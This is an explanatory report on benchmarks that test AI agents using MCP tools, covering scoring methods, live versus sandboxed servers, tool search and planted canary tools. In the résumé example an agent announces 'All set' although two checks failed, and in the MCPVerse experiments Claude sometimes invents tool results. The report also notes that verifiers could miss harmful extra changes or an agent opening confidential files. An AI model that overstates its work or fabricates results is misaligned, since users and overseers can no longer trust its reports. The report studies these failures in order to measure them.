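Each MCP-Atlas server runs in a container, an isolated package of software that the harness restarts between tasks, but its calls can go out to the real service. A web search, for example, reaches the real web. For tools that store documents, databases or files, Scale AI loads fixed data in advance, so a query to a company database returns those preloaded records.

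To score an answer, the evaluators split the correct answer into claims, short statements that someone can check separately. An LLM judge reads the model's final answer and one claim at a time, and gives 1 if the answer fully covers the claim, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it does not. With $m$ claims and a score $c_j$ for claim $j$, the coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j, \qquad c_j \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

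The model passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

The strictness of this threshold depends on the number of claims. With four or five claims, a model can miss one completely and still pass, with a coverage of 0.75 or 0.8. With three claims, a model that misses one fails, with a coverage of 0.67. The average task has 4.7 claims. The judge may also accept numbers within 5% of the stored value, so some figures can change slightly without breaking the task.

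Bandi and colleagues also store a reference trajectory for each task, but they use it only to diagnose failures. A model can take any route to the answer, and wasted calls do not lower its pass rate.

### The advertising task

In one published task, for example, a user researching how well advertising works asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. The user also asks for the start date and locality of the company's own advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate among those that started between 2015 and 2023.

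Bandi and colleagues list 12 tools for the task, nine of them distractors. The three calls in the reference trajectory search the paper archive arXiv for the abstract, search the workspace app Notion for a database about advertising, and query that database. The distractors include tools for the chat service Slack, for looking up the owners of web domains, and for a "memory" server that stores facts as a graph. The user refers to the database only as "our own online database", so the model has to find out where the data are.

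Scale AI published the scores of two models on this task:

| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper exists and has a certain title | 1 | 1 |
| The paper has a certain abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15% | 0 | 1 |
| They started on 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017 | 0 | 1 |
| Their localities are National, International and International | 0 | 1 |
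| **Coverage** | **0.4** | **1.0** |

GLM 4.5 found the paper and then searched the memory server for the campaigns, but that server held only information about a construction company and its staff. The model told the user that it could not find the campaign data and suggested checking the advertising database directly. It never tried Notion, although the Notion tools were available. The answer was honest about what was missing, but the scoring gives no credit for that.

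GPT-5 found the Notion database. It gave the 2017 campaign as its answer and listed the other two in a note about the tie, which was enough for full marks.

That note decided the result. The user asked about a single campaign, so a model could reasonably have reported only the one from 2017. Even if the judge had given half marks for each of the last three claims, the coverage would have been 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7, and the model would have failed. All claims count equally, regardless of how much they matter to the user, so a model that gave the paper's title and all the campaign details but omitted the abstract would have scored 0.8 and passed, even though the user asked for the abstract first.

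### Scores on MCP-Atlas

In the first version of the paper by Bandi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 62.3%, and GPT-5 reached 44.5%. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge and the limits on tool use and re-scored the models, which raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 69.8%. The old and new figures are therefore not directly comparable.

On 25 October 2026, the leaderboard of Scale AI had these models at the top:

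| Model | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |

Scale AI lowers a model's rank only when another model's whole range lies above its own, so the first five models share first place. Gemini 3.5 Flash is next and ranks lower because its range ends at 85.9%, while Muse Spark 1.1's starts at 86.15%.

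The benchmark may soon be unable to separate the best models. Bandi and colleagues note that some claims depend on an ambiguous reading of the prompt, so even a perfect agent might not pass every task. They do not estimate how many tasks this affects, so the 12% of tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 failed include an unknown number of faulty ones.

Scale AI published 500 of the tasks with their answers and kept the other 500 private to detect models that had learned the answers. Of the 20 models for which it gives pass rates on both the public half and the full set, 19 did better on the public half. GPT-5.4 passed 75.4% of the public tasks and 70.6% of all tasks, which implies 65.8% on the private ones. The public tasks are probably just easier. Training on the published answers could also cause such a gap, but o3 Pro, which OpenAI released before the benchmark came out, has a similar one, with 48.8%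 on the public half and an implied 40.2% on the private half.

Live servers create another way for answers to leak. Several MCP-Atlas servers search the web, and a search could in principle return the published answers during the test.

### What live servers add

Real tools have odd rules that a benchmark author might not think to invent. The Yahoo Finance server in MCP-Universe, for example, requires different start and end dates even for a single day's price. Luo and colleagues found that models often entered the same date for both and got an error.

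They then let two models try out the tools before starting the tasks. With this practice, GPT-4.1 solved three more of the 39 browser tasks, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet solved three more of the 40 finance tasks. But Claude 4.0 Sonnet did worse on the browser tasks, and GPT-4.1 did no better on the finance tasks. These differences are too small to show that practice helps in general.

Real services also return a lot of text that the model does not need. A browser server may send the full code of a web page, and a finance server may send daily prices for several years. Luo and colleagues added a second agent that summarised each result. This improved the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet on map tasks but left their scores on browser and finance tasks unchanged or lower, perhaps because the summaries left out details that the models needed later.

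Real errors and rate limits are harder to use in a fair test, because a service may fail during one model's run but not during another's. The MCP-Atlas harness therefore allows up to five retries per task and gives the model a summary of the tool errors. This makes the ranking fairer but removes some of the difficulty an agent would face in ordinary use.

Current data is more valuable when the questions have answers that change. MCP-Universe and LiveMCP-101 include questions about today's prices and listings, which people often need a tool to answer. MCP-Atlas leaves such questions out, so its answers stay fixed, as in older benchmarks, even though the model has to get many of them from live services.

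### What live servers rule out

The biggest restriction is on actions that change something. In the first version of their paper, Bandi and colleagues limit MCP-Atlas to reading, because writing would alter the state of real services. The tasks therefore don't require a model to create records, send messages or modify files. The benchmark includes a Slack server, for instance, but only tests whether a model can find information there. A similar test on the meeting-room server from the start of this report could have the model find the cheapest free room but not book it.

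Because MCP-Atlas tasks don't let agents write, they leave out mistaken writes, the kind of mistake that mattered most in Cuadron and colleagues' analysis of τ-bench. An agent that cancels the wrong flight may not be able to undo it, whereas it can repeat a mistaken lookup. Allowing the tasks to write would not be enough to catch such mistakes, since the judge evaluates only the final answer and not the state of the service.

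Live tests can include some write operations if the evaluator owns whatever the model changes. In MCP-Universe, models create repositories, files and pull requests in a GitHub account set up for the test. In LiveMCP-101, they save reports and spreadsheets. Neither approach extends easily to actions that cost money or involve other people. The flight task in MCP-Universe, for example, asks only for the price, and the user adds, "I only want to see the price".

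Live services also make tests harder to repeat. Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each server's software, but they cannot control changes to the service behind it. They expect a few tasks to become impossible or trivial as services change. Other researchers also need their own accounts for some services to rerun the whole benchmark.

Finally, the evaluator cannot set up specific conditions on a service that someone else runs. To test whether an agent recovers when a payment fails halfway through, the evaluator would have to wait for a real failure and hope every model encountered the same one. For tasks that change data, Bandi and colleagues plan to use controlled synthetic environments instead.

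## Tests against sandboxed and replayed servers

A model can safely create, edit and delete things if the evaluator controls the systems behind the tools. The model still calls MCP tools, usually with the same names and parameters as real ones, but the page it deletes or the customer it emails exists only for the test. The evaluator can restore everything afterwards.

Five benchmarks test models against sandboxed or replayed servers, in three ways. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Tool Decathlon*, or Toolathlon (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), connect the tools to real software and control its contents. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and ComplexMCP (Li and colleagues) simulate the services in code. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records a real system's responses and replays them.

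| Benchmark | Tasks | Behind the tools | What the verifier compares | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark | 127 | Real software on five servers | Final state with a list of requirements | 4 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | Real software on 32 servers | Final state with the correct result | 3 |
| MCPAgentBench | 178 | Mock code for 141 tools | The model's calls with one fixed solution | 4 |
| ComplexMCP | 47 | Seven simulated apps and some simple tools | The whole final state with the correct one | 3 |
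| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 | Stored responses from a real system | The diagnosis and the evidence collected | One score per model |

### Real software with prepared contents

MCPMark has 30 tasks on a file system, 28 on Notion, 25 on a web browser controlled through Playwright, 23 on GitHub and 21 on PostgreSQL databases. The files and databases are local, but the Notion and GitHub tools call the companies' real services. For those two, the evaluators control only their own workspace or repository, which they fill before a run and restore afterwards.

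The tasks begin from 38 prepared states. The Notion pages come from public templates, such as a travel planner, and the GitHub repositories have realistic development histories. The model gets up to 100 turns and one hour per task. A script then inspects the result, and the harness resets the environment.

Experts and AI agents wrote the tasks together, and each task took three to five hours of expert work. The verification scripts average 210 lines of code. To test a script, the expert altered the final state by hand and checked that the script could tell success from failure. If no model solved a task, Wu and colleagues rechecked that it was valid.

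### A résumé task from start to finish

One of the Notion tasks starts with a page called "Online Resume". It has contact details, a section on interests and a list of projects, including one called GUIMark that ran from May to August 2023. The model has to:

1. delete the outdated project;
2. add a project called MCPMark;
3. add a divider, a heading and a paragraph after the projects;
4. add a section with at least three skills below the interests.

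In the run that Wu and colleagues show, the model searches for the page, reads its contents, and updates the project database and the page. It then tells the user "All set" and describes what it did. The verifier reads the page and makes five checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The new project is there | Passed |
| The outdated project is gone | Passed |
| The skills section is below the interests | Passed |
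| The divider, heading and paragraph follow the projects | Failed, none found |
| The page lists at least three new skills | Failed, only one found |

The run therefore counts as a failure despite its closing message, and the harness restores the original page. Most failures on MCPMark are of this kind. In over 80% of GPT-5's failures at its high reasoning setting, the run finished normally and only the verifier detected the problem.

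### Success once and success every time

Because the harness restores the same starting state, evaluators can repeat a task and measure how consistent a model is. They use two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in $k$ runs. Pass^k, the measure from τ-bench, requires success in all $k$. For a single task with independent runs and a probability of success $p$, the expected values are

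$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $k = 4$, pass@4 is $1 - 0.3^4$, or about 99%, and pass^4 is $0.7^4$, or about 24%, so the same agent can look almost perfect or quite unreliable depending on which figure its developer reports.

Wu and colleagues measured a large gap between the two:

| Model | Average of single runs | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
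| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 52.56% | 68.50% | 33.86% |
| Grok 4 | 31.69% | 44.88% | 18.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.15% | 44.88% | 12.60% |
| o3 | 25.39% | 43.31% | 12.60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 24.80% | 40.94% | 12.60% |

These are all 2025 models, and much stronger ones have come out since. GPT-5's percentages mean that it solved 43 tasks in every run, 44 in some runs and 40 in none. It solved all 21 PostgreSQL tasks at least once, but only ten in all four runs.

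You can't work out pass^4 from the average success rate of single runs. If GPT-5 had the same 52.56% chance of solving every task, its pass@4 would be 95% and its pass^4 would be 8%. The measured values are much closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5 almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so extra runs change little on those tasks.

Pass@4 is useful if someone can check each attempt and discard the bad ones, and if every attempt starts from the same state. If an agent deletes the wrong page on its first attempt, the page is still missing on the second unless the user has a backup. For work that changes real data, pass^4 is usually the better metric.

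Repeated runs can also be expensive. GPT-5 cost about $1 per task, so running all 127 tasks four times cost roughly $500. Claude Opus 4.1 cost about $9 per task, so the same four runs would have cost about $4,700. Wu and colleagues report neither pass@4 nor pass^4 for that model.

### Toolathlon and its crowded inboxes

Toolathlon covers more software, with 604 tools on 32 servers. Some tools call remote services such as Google Sheets and Notion. Li, Zhao and colleagues run open-source software in containers for others. Simulating a realistic Gmail inbox would require every evaluator to register hundreds of accounts to send the messages and to reset the inbox before each run. The benchmark therefore replaces Gmail with the mail server Poste.io, where a script can create dozens of accounts.

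In one task, a teacher asks the model to grade a homework assignment. The model must find the submissions in an inbox, download the Python files and run each one. It then enters a score of 10 in the course software Canvas if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The contents of the inbox affect the difficulty, since the same request would be easier if each student had sent a single, clear email. Of the 108 tasks, 72 start from a prepared state, as this one does.

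Each task has its own verification script. Most correct results can be stored in advance, but some change over time, such as the list of Nvidia's largest shareholders. For those, the script looks up the current answer, as the dynamic evaluators in MCP-Universe do.

The requests are often deliberately vague. In a task about job applicants, the user asks the model to update a Notion page from a set of résumés without specifying the format, so the model has to infer it from the existing entries. Li, Zhao and colleagues criticise MCPMark for spelling out the steps in its instructions, which average 289 words. Wu and colleagues say that future versions of MCPMark could include requests with ambiguous intent.

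Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate on Toolathlon in 2025, averaging 38.6% over three runs, with a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. GPT-5 came second at 30.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best open-weight model at 20.1%. Toolathlon's pass^3 is not directly comparable with MCPMark's pass^4, which requires a model to succeed in four runs instead of three.

Many open-source servers had bugs or lacked functions that the tasks needed, so Li, Zhao and colleagues repaired them or wrote their own. This keeps a model from failing because of a broken tool, but an agent in ordinary use may have to work with the unrepaired servers.

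### Simulated services

MCPAgentBench keeps the definitions of real tools but replaces the software behind them. Liu and colleagues collected more than 20,000 tool definitions and selected 141. A language model wrote a short Python function to stand in for each tool, and experts reviewed the code. For each task, the model being tested starts with a list of 20 tools, some of them distractors.

The benchmark does not check a final state. A script compares the model's calls with a single predefined solution, including the arguments unless several would be acceptable. The order does not matter for the main score, the Task Finish Score (TFS):

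$$\text{TFS} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of calls in the solution to task $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model made exactly those calls and 0 otherwise. A task with four calls therefore counts four times as much as a task with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score over four runs, 71.6, followed by o3 with 66.0 and GLM-4.6 with 65.1.

This has the same weakness as the call matching in BFCL. A model fails for making one harmless extra lookup, even if it gets everything else right. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent other mistakes of this kind by editing the tasks until each had a unique solution.

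A second score also requires the model to follow the solution in making calls either in parallel or one after another. On everyday tasks with two parallel calls, GPT-5 fell from 73.75 on the first score to 0 on the second. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also scored 0 on all the two-call parallel tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the models, but an exact zero for all three suggests that a setting in the API or the harness may have prevented parallel calls.

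ComplexMCP, by contrast, simulates services that retain the effects of the model's actions. Its apps include chat, shopping, flights and share trading, and they keep their data in one large nested record. A seed determines which users, messages and prices from a synthetic collection appear in that record. Changing the seed can change the people and permissions in a task, so a memorised sequence of calls is less useful.

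The verifier compares the final record with both the initial one and the correct one. Let $T$ be the number of values that should change, $M$ the number that the model changed correctly, and $M_b$ the number that it changed although they should have stayed the same. Li and colleagues then define a completion rate and a misbehaving rate:

$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T}$$

A run succeeds only if its completion rate $R_c$ is 1 and its misbehaving rate $R_b$ is 0. Suppose a booking on the meeting-room server should change four values, and a model makes all four changes but also overwrites the room in somebody else's booking. Its completion rate is 1, but its misbehaving rate is 1/4, so it fails. An agent that does nothing also fails because its completion rate is 0, whereas such an agent received credit on τ-bench.

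Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, made 85.79% of the required changes on average but completed only 55.31% of the tasks. The models often acted as if an app were empty at the start. In one example, the shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The model adds the requested items and checks out without looking in the cart, so the user also buys the banana.

### Replaying a recorded incident

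Cloud-OpsBench tests whether an agent can find the cause of a failure in a cloud system. On a live system, the same injected fault can be more or less severe from one run to the next, depending on traffic and available computing power. Two agents might then investigate different incidents. Wang and colleagues avoid this by recording each incident once:

1. They inject a fault into one of two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services or a train ticket system with 41. Both run on a real cluster managed by Kubernetes, which distributes software across machines.
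2. They check that the fault has the intended effect. Kubernetes can sometimes work around a fault by moving a program to another machine. Of 800 planned cases, they rejected 46.
3. They run 12 diagnostic tools on the objects in the system and store the responses. A shop case has 599 stored responses on average, and a ticket case has 1,708.
4. At test time, the agent gets a description of the problem and chooses its own queries. The interface returns the stored response, or an error or empty result if the query falls outside the store.
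5. The agent names the faulty component and the type of fault. It must get both right.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues run the agents in a ReAct scaffold with at most 20 steps. They use MCP only to connect two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, to the diagnostic tools. They set the models' temperature to 0 to reduce variation and report one score per model on each application.

GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on the shop, with 78% of the cases correct, and GPT-5 was the most accurate on the ticket system, with 68%. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy ticket cases and 89% of the medium ones but none of the hard ones, where slow performance in one service spreads to others.

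The benchmark also scores the agent's investigation. In one shop case, a service sends its traffic only to programs labelled `env=production`, but the intended programs lack that label. The evidence is complete if the agent satisfies

$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)]$$

where each $M$ is a fact that the agent must find. It has to see that the service has nowhere to send traffic ($M_1$). It must then either read a configuration file that shows the mismatch ($M_4$) or look up both the label the service requires ($M_2$) and the labels the programs have ($M_3$). Several tools can reveal the same fact, so agents can take different routes.

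GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases. Such an agent might recommend a repair without having looked at the faulty setting. In another experiment, all the agents ran on GLM-5.1 with a limit of 50 tool calls. Codex collected complete evidence in 83% of the shop cases, compared with 68% for ReAct. The difference in correct diagnoses was smaller (86% compared with 81%), and Codex used 2.3 times as many tokens.

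Replay works well for diagnosis because queries do not change the system. Once an agent can make changes, the right response to a query depends on what the agent has already done. An agent that could choose from 20 changes at each step could produce 8,000 different histories in three steps, and each might need its own set of responses. Cloud-OpsBench therefore asks agents to find faults but not to repair them.

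### Errors that a simulation leaves out

Li, Zhao and colleagues object that simplified synthetic data "drastically reduce realism". A simulated service produces only the errors its author thought of, so it could easily lack a quirk like the Yahoo Finance server's date rule.

MCPMark provides some evidence that such details matter. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same GitHub tasks through two different MCP servers. It solved 16.3% with GitHub's official server and 31.5% with one from KlavisAI. On Notion, the figures were 21.4% and 34.8%. The underlying services were the same, so the gap probably comes from how the servers describe their tools, report errors and format results. A simulation that is tidier than the real server could raise scores in the same way.

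Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that an unstable remote server makes results hard to reproduce, and they present MCPAgentBench, a simulated benchmark, as a complement to live tests. ComplexMCP, also simulated, includes repeatable random failures, though Li and colleagues still had to choose which kinds to simulate.

It is also unclear which errors are most important to simulate. In Toolathlon, models that ran into more tool execution errors did not have significantly lower success rates, perhaps because error messages help a model correct itself. For most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Very long tool outputs, which appeared in about 15% to 35% of runs depending on the model, also lowered most models' success rates. A simulation with short, clean outputs would miss this problem even if its error messages were realistic.

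### Valid queries outside the store

Replay can penalize an agent for making a sensible query that the designers did not expect. Returning an empty result is especially risky because the agent may conclude that there is nothing to find. A generated response, as in StableToolBench, would supply the missing result but could be wrong.

Wang and colleagues reply that they ran the supported tools over the valid arguments in each case, rather than guessing which queries an agent would make. The interface also treats differently worded but equivalent queries as the same. They kept a case only if the store contained all the facts needed for the diagnosis, which guarantees that an agent can solve the case, but not that every reasonable approach will work. They do not report how often agents' queries fell outside the store, which would show how serious the problem is.

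They checked whether the evidence score is too strict. Of 100 sampled runs with a correct diagnosis but incomplete evidence, 95 had real gaps in the investigation. The other five had established the cause by a valid route that the designers had not listed. Counting those runs as complete would change the evidence scores by less than two percentage points.

### Damage that the verifier does not check

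A script that checks only for the requested changes can miss harmful ones. None of the five checks in the résumé example would fail if the model had also deleted the user's contact details. Wu and colleagues tested their scripts on both good and bad final states, but those tests cover only the kinds of damage the experts thought to try.

ComplexMCP's comparison of the whole record and AppWorld's check that nothing else changed are both safer. But comparing the whole record requires a complete description of the correct final state. Li and colleagues designed each task to have only one correct outcome, and they ignore values such as timestamps and random identifiers. The correct state is harder to describe for real software, which may update many fields on its own, and for open-ended requests, such as writing a résumé paragraph, where two good answers can have completely different words. For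 such tasks, an evaluator could check the requested parts with a script and compare everything else with a copy from before the run.

Even a perfect comparison of states can miss some harm. If an agent opens a confidential file it did not need, the file stays unchanged, so the evaluator has to check the trajectory to see that the agent opened it.

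## Experiments on finding the right tool

A model can fail any of these tests because it never found the right tool or because it found the tool and used it badly, and the score is the same in both cases. To tell these failures apart, researchers have run the same tasks with different sets of tools or different ways of searching for them.

### Three meanings of dynamic tool discovery

"Dynamic tool discovery" can mean that the client requests each server's list of tools when a run starts, instead of using definitions that a developer wrote into the test. Nearly all MCP benchmarks do this, but the discovery is mostly handled by the software rather than the model. The model receives a list of tool definitions in its input, just as it would in BFCL.

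Finding the right tool can also mean searching a catalogue that is too large to show the model at once. The model starts with a search tool and has to describe what it needs. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 527 tools, and *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests it with more than 18,000. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a search mode with modes that preload the tools.

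Finally, the term can mean coping with tools that change during a task. None of the benchmarks in this section tests that. Lei and colleagues' harness collects the tools once, before the task begins, and Mo and colleagues package their servers so that every run has the same tools. An evaluator could test it by replacing the meeting-room server's `hold_room` tool with a renamed version halfway through a booking. The harness would also have to request the tool list again, or the model would never receive the new name.

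Many benchmarks preload a short list of tools and test whether the model can select from it, without requiring search or adaptation. MCP-Atlas, for example, shows the model 6 to 37 tools per task, and MCPAgentBench shows 20. Selecting from such short lists causes relatively few failures. In an automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues attributed 9.0% to choosing the wrong tool. They left experiments on the number of distractors to future work, so we cannot tell from their results how much harder a longer list would be.

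### What a long tool list costs

A harness that shows the model every tool has to fit all the tool schemas into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If there are $n$ tools with an average of $s$ tokens each, the definitions take up $n \times s$ tokens. MCPVerse has 552 tools, with an average of about 266 tokens:

$$552 \times 266 \approx 147{,}000$$

A model with a window of 200,000 tokens would have about 53,000 left after the definitions for the task, its reasoning and the tool results. A model with a window of 128,000 could not fit the definitions at all. As in ComplexMCP, the harness sends the definitions again with every model call, so ten calls would send about 1.5 million tokens of definitions. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but it takes up just as much of the window. At the same average size, the 18,505 tools in TheMCPCompany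 would need about 4.9 million tokens, several times the largest window of any model in these experiments.

Tool search avoids most of this overhead by loading a definition only when the model needs it. The model sends a query, and a search component called a retriever returns the definitions of a few matching tools. Anthropic introduced a tool of this kind in November 2025. In its example, more than 50 MCP tools take up about 72,000 tokens, which suggests much longer definitions than those in MCPVerse. With tool search, the search tool takes up about 500 tokens and the three to five tools it finds take up about 3,000. Including the rest of the input, the total falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a reduction of 89%, though Anthropic reports 85%.

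Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI measured a smaller reduction in token use and no gain in accuracy for GPT-5.4, which it released in 2026. *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the model starts with a short list of the available tools and fetches full definitions on demand. VentureBeat reports that tool search cut total token use by 47% at the same accuracy on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected. Anthropic's percentage covers the tokens in the input before work begins, while OpenAI's covers all the tokens used on the tasks, including tool results, which tool search does not shorten.

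The gain in accuracy may depend on how well a model already handles a long list of tools. Opus 4.5 gained less than Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. But each company tested its own models on different tasks, so this is only a guess.

In January 2026, Anthropic extended tool search to MCP tools in its coding agent, Claude Code, according to the software company Tessl. An evaluator who uses such a product as the scaffold may therefore be testing tool search without planning to.

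### Adding tools to the same tasks

The simplest experiment is to keep the tasks the same and connect more servers. In their main test, Luo and colleagues connected only the servers relevant to each MCP-Universe task. The fall in Claude 4.0 Sonnet's score on map tasks, mentioned earlier, came from a rerun with seven servers and 94 tools. GPT-4.1's scores fell too:

| Model and tasks | Relevant servers only | Seven servers |
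|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, maps | 10 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1, browser | 9 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
| GPT-4.1, finance | 16 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Each difference is small enough that chance could explain it. All three are in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely, but Luo and colleagues chose them as examples.

Letting models practise with the tools first had mixed results on the live servers. Practice can teach a model about quirks that a tool's description omits, but it helps the model choose between 94 tools only if its mistakes come from not knowing what the tools do.

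Lei and colleagues varied the number of tools much more in MCPVerse, which has 250 tasks, such as finding flights, querying databases and editing files. In the smallest setting, the model gets only the servers that human annotators found necessary for the task. The middle setting has 32 servers with more than 220 tools, and the largest has all 65 servers. There is also a search setting, in which the model describes the servers it needs and a retriever connects the five closest matches.

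| Model | Needed servers | 32 servers | 65 servers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 23.4%* | – | 45.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | – | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% | 39.4% |

\* Tool definitions written into the prompt. A dash means no reported result.

When the number of servers rose from 32 to 65, Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell 18 points and Qwen3-235B's fell 22. The effect of going from only the needed servers to 32 is less clear. Lei and colleagues conclude that larger tool sets can help capable models, but their evidence comes mostly from Qwen. They also count Claude and GLM-4.5 as having improved, though Claude's score barely changed and GLM-4.5's gain amounts to only about ten tasks.

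Extra tools could plausibly help by giving a model alternatives when the intended tool fails. In one task, Claude used the intended tool but gave an authentication setting as text when the tool required true or false. With only the needed servers, it got an authorisation error and gave up. With 32 servers, it got the same error, switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task. Adding servers can also make the right tool harder to spot, and the score combines both effects.

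GPT-5's drop from 68.1% to 23.4% was probably caused by the way it was given the tools. OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues wrote the definitions into the system prompt and had the model reply in a special format. They also tried this format on other models to check its effect. With only the needed servers, GPT-5 did equally well in both formats. With 32 servers, the prompt format lowered Claude's score from 62.4% to 15.1%, because Claude often invented tool results instead of waiting for them. The format seems to hurt performance mostly when there are many tools, so GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle 220 tools passed in the normal way.

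The scores with search suggest a shared bottleneck. The four models that Lei and colleagues tested with search scored between 44.8% and 68.1% when given the needed servers, but only between 39.4% and 45.0% when they had to search for them. All four used the same retriever and chose their servers before starting the task, so a model that later needed a different server could not search again. Anthropic's tool allows searches during the task, which may be one reason search raised scores with that tool but lowered most of them in this experiment.

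### More data behind the same tools

Tool results also fill the context window, and they grow with the amount of data behind the tools. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured this effect by adding data while keeping the request and the tools the same. It adapts 15 tasks from Toolathlon and simulates services such as email and Google Calendar. In one task, the model has to collect final exam details from course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The evaluators can add courses, exams and irrelevant messages.

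They measure the size of an environment by the number of tokens in all the tool outputs that an agent would need to read. There are seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and 75 versions of the tasks at each size. These are the results for four models at four of the sizes:

| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
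| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 leads by a wide margin in the smallest environment but falls behind GPT-5.2 in the two largest shown here. A benchmark with nearly empty accounts could therefore rank models differently from one with realistic accounts.

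When they had more data, agents often stopped looking too soon. In one run, an agent had to find certain products in a shop that sold more than 200. It read the first page, which listed 100 products, found none that qualified and stopped. In another run, the agent made a different mistake. It read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Some of the decline may come from the extra work that more data can require, rather than from long contexts. A single mistake fails the task, so a model that handles each exam correctly 99% of the time has a 90% chance of passing with ten exams but only a 37% chance with 100.

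Zeng and colleagues also tried programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls the tools and returns only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. The gain is consistent with both explanations, because code keeps long outputs out of the context and makes it easy to go through every page of a catalogue.

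### Planted tools that reveal a model's mistakes

Adding tools can lower a model's score, but the lower score doesn't show why the model chose badly. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (August 2026) tried to find out why by planting altered copies of real tools. Each copy, called a canary tool, has a particular flaw, so a model that calls it has probably made a particular kind of mistake. For example, when asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 ignored `convert_units` and called the planted `advanced_convert_units`, which was advertised as having "research-grade" accuracy.

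Anand and Chattaraj gave eight models 120 tasks with 12 real tools on five simulated servers. The models did each task under three conditions: with no canaries, with the canary types chosen for that task, and with all six types. Each condition used three different tool orders, for a total of 8,640 runs. The percentages below are the share of tasks on which a model called a canary of the given type, counting only tasks for which Anand and Chattaraj had chosen that type. The hosted models are the six they accessed through Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model.

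| Canary type | Flaw | Hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Promises more power than the task needs | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Works only for a special case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old data, as its description states | 2.1% | 14.4% |
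| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires an input the model does not have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The hosted models rarely called the last four types, whose flaws a careful reader could see in the tool schema. They more often called the first two, whose flaws are harder to see there. A tool that requires a login is hard to avoid if its description doesn't mention the requirement. A model that prefers a tool advertised as more accurate has not clearly made a mistake, since nothing in the description suggests that the tool is worse. The capability mirage may therefore measure a preference for impressive descriptions more than a failure of reasoning.

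To test the effect of wording, Anand and Chattaraj toned down some of the descriptions without changing the tools. "Research-grade accuracy" became "extended precision", for example. GPT-4.1 then called the capability mirage on 49.2% of the relevant tasks, down from 57.9%. The stronger wording explains some of these calls, but the model still made most of them after the change.

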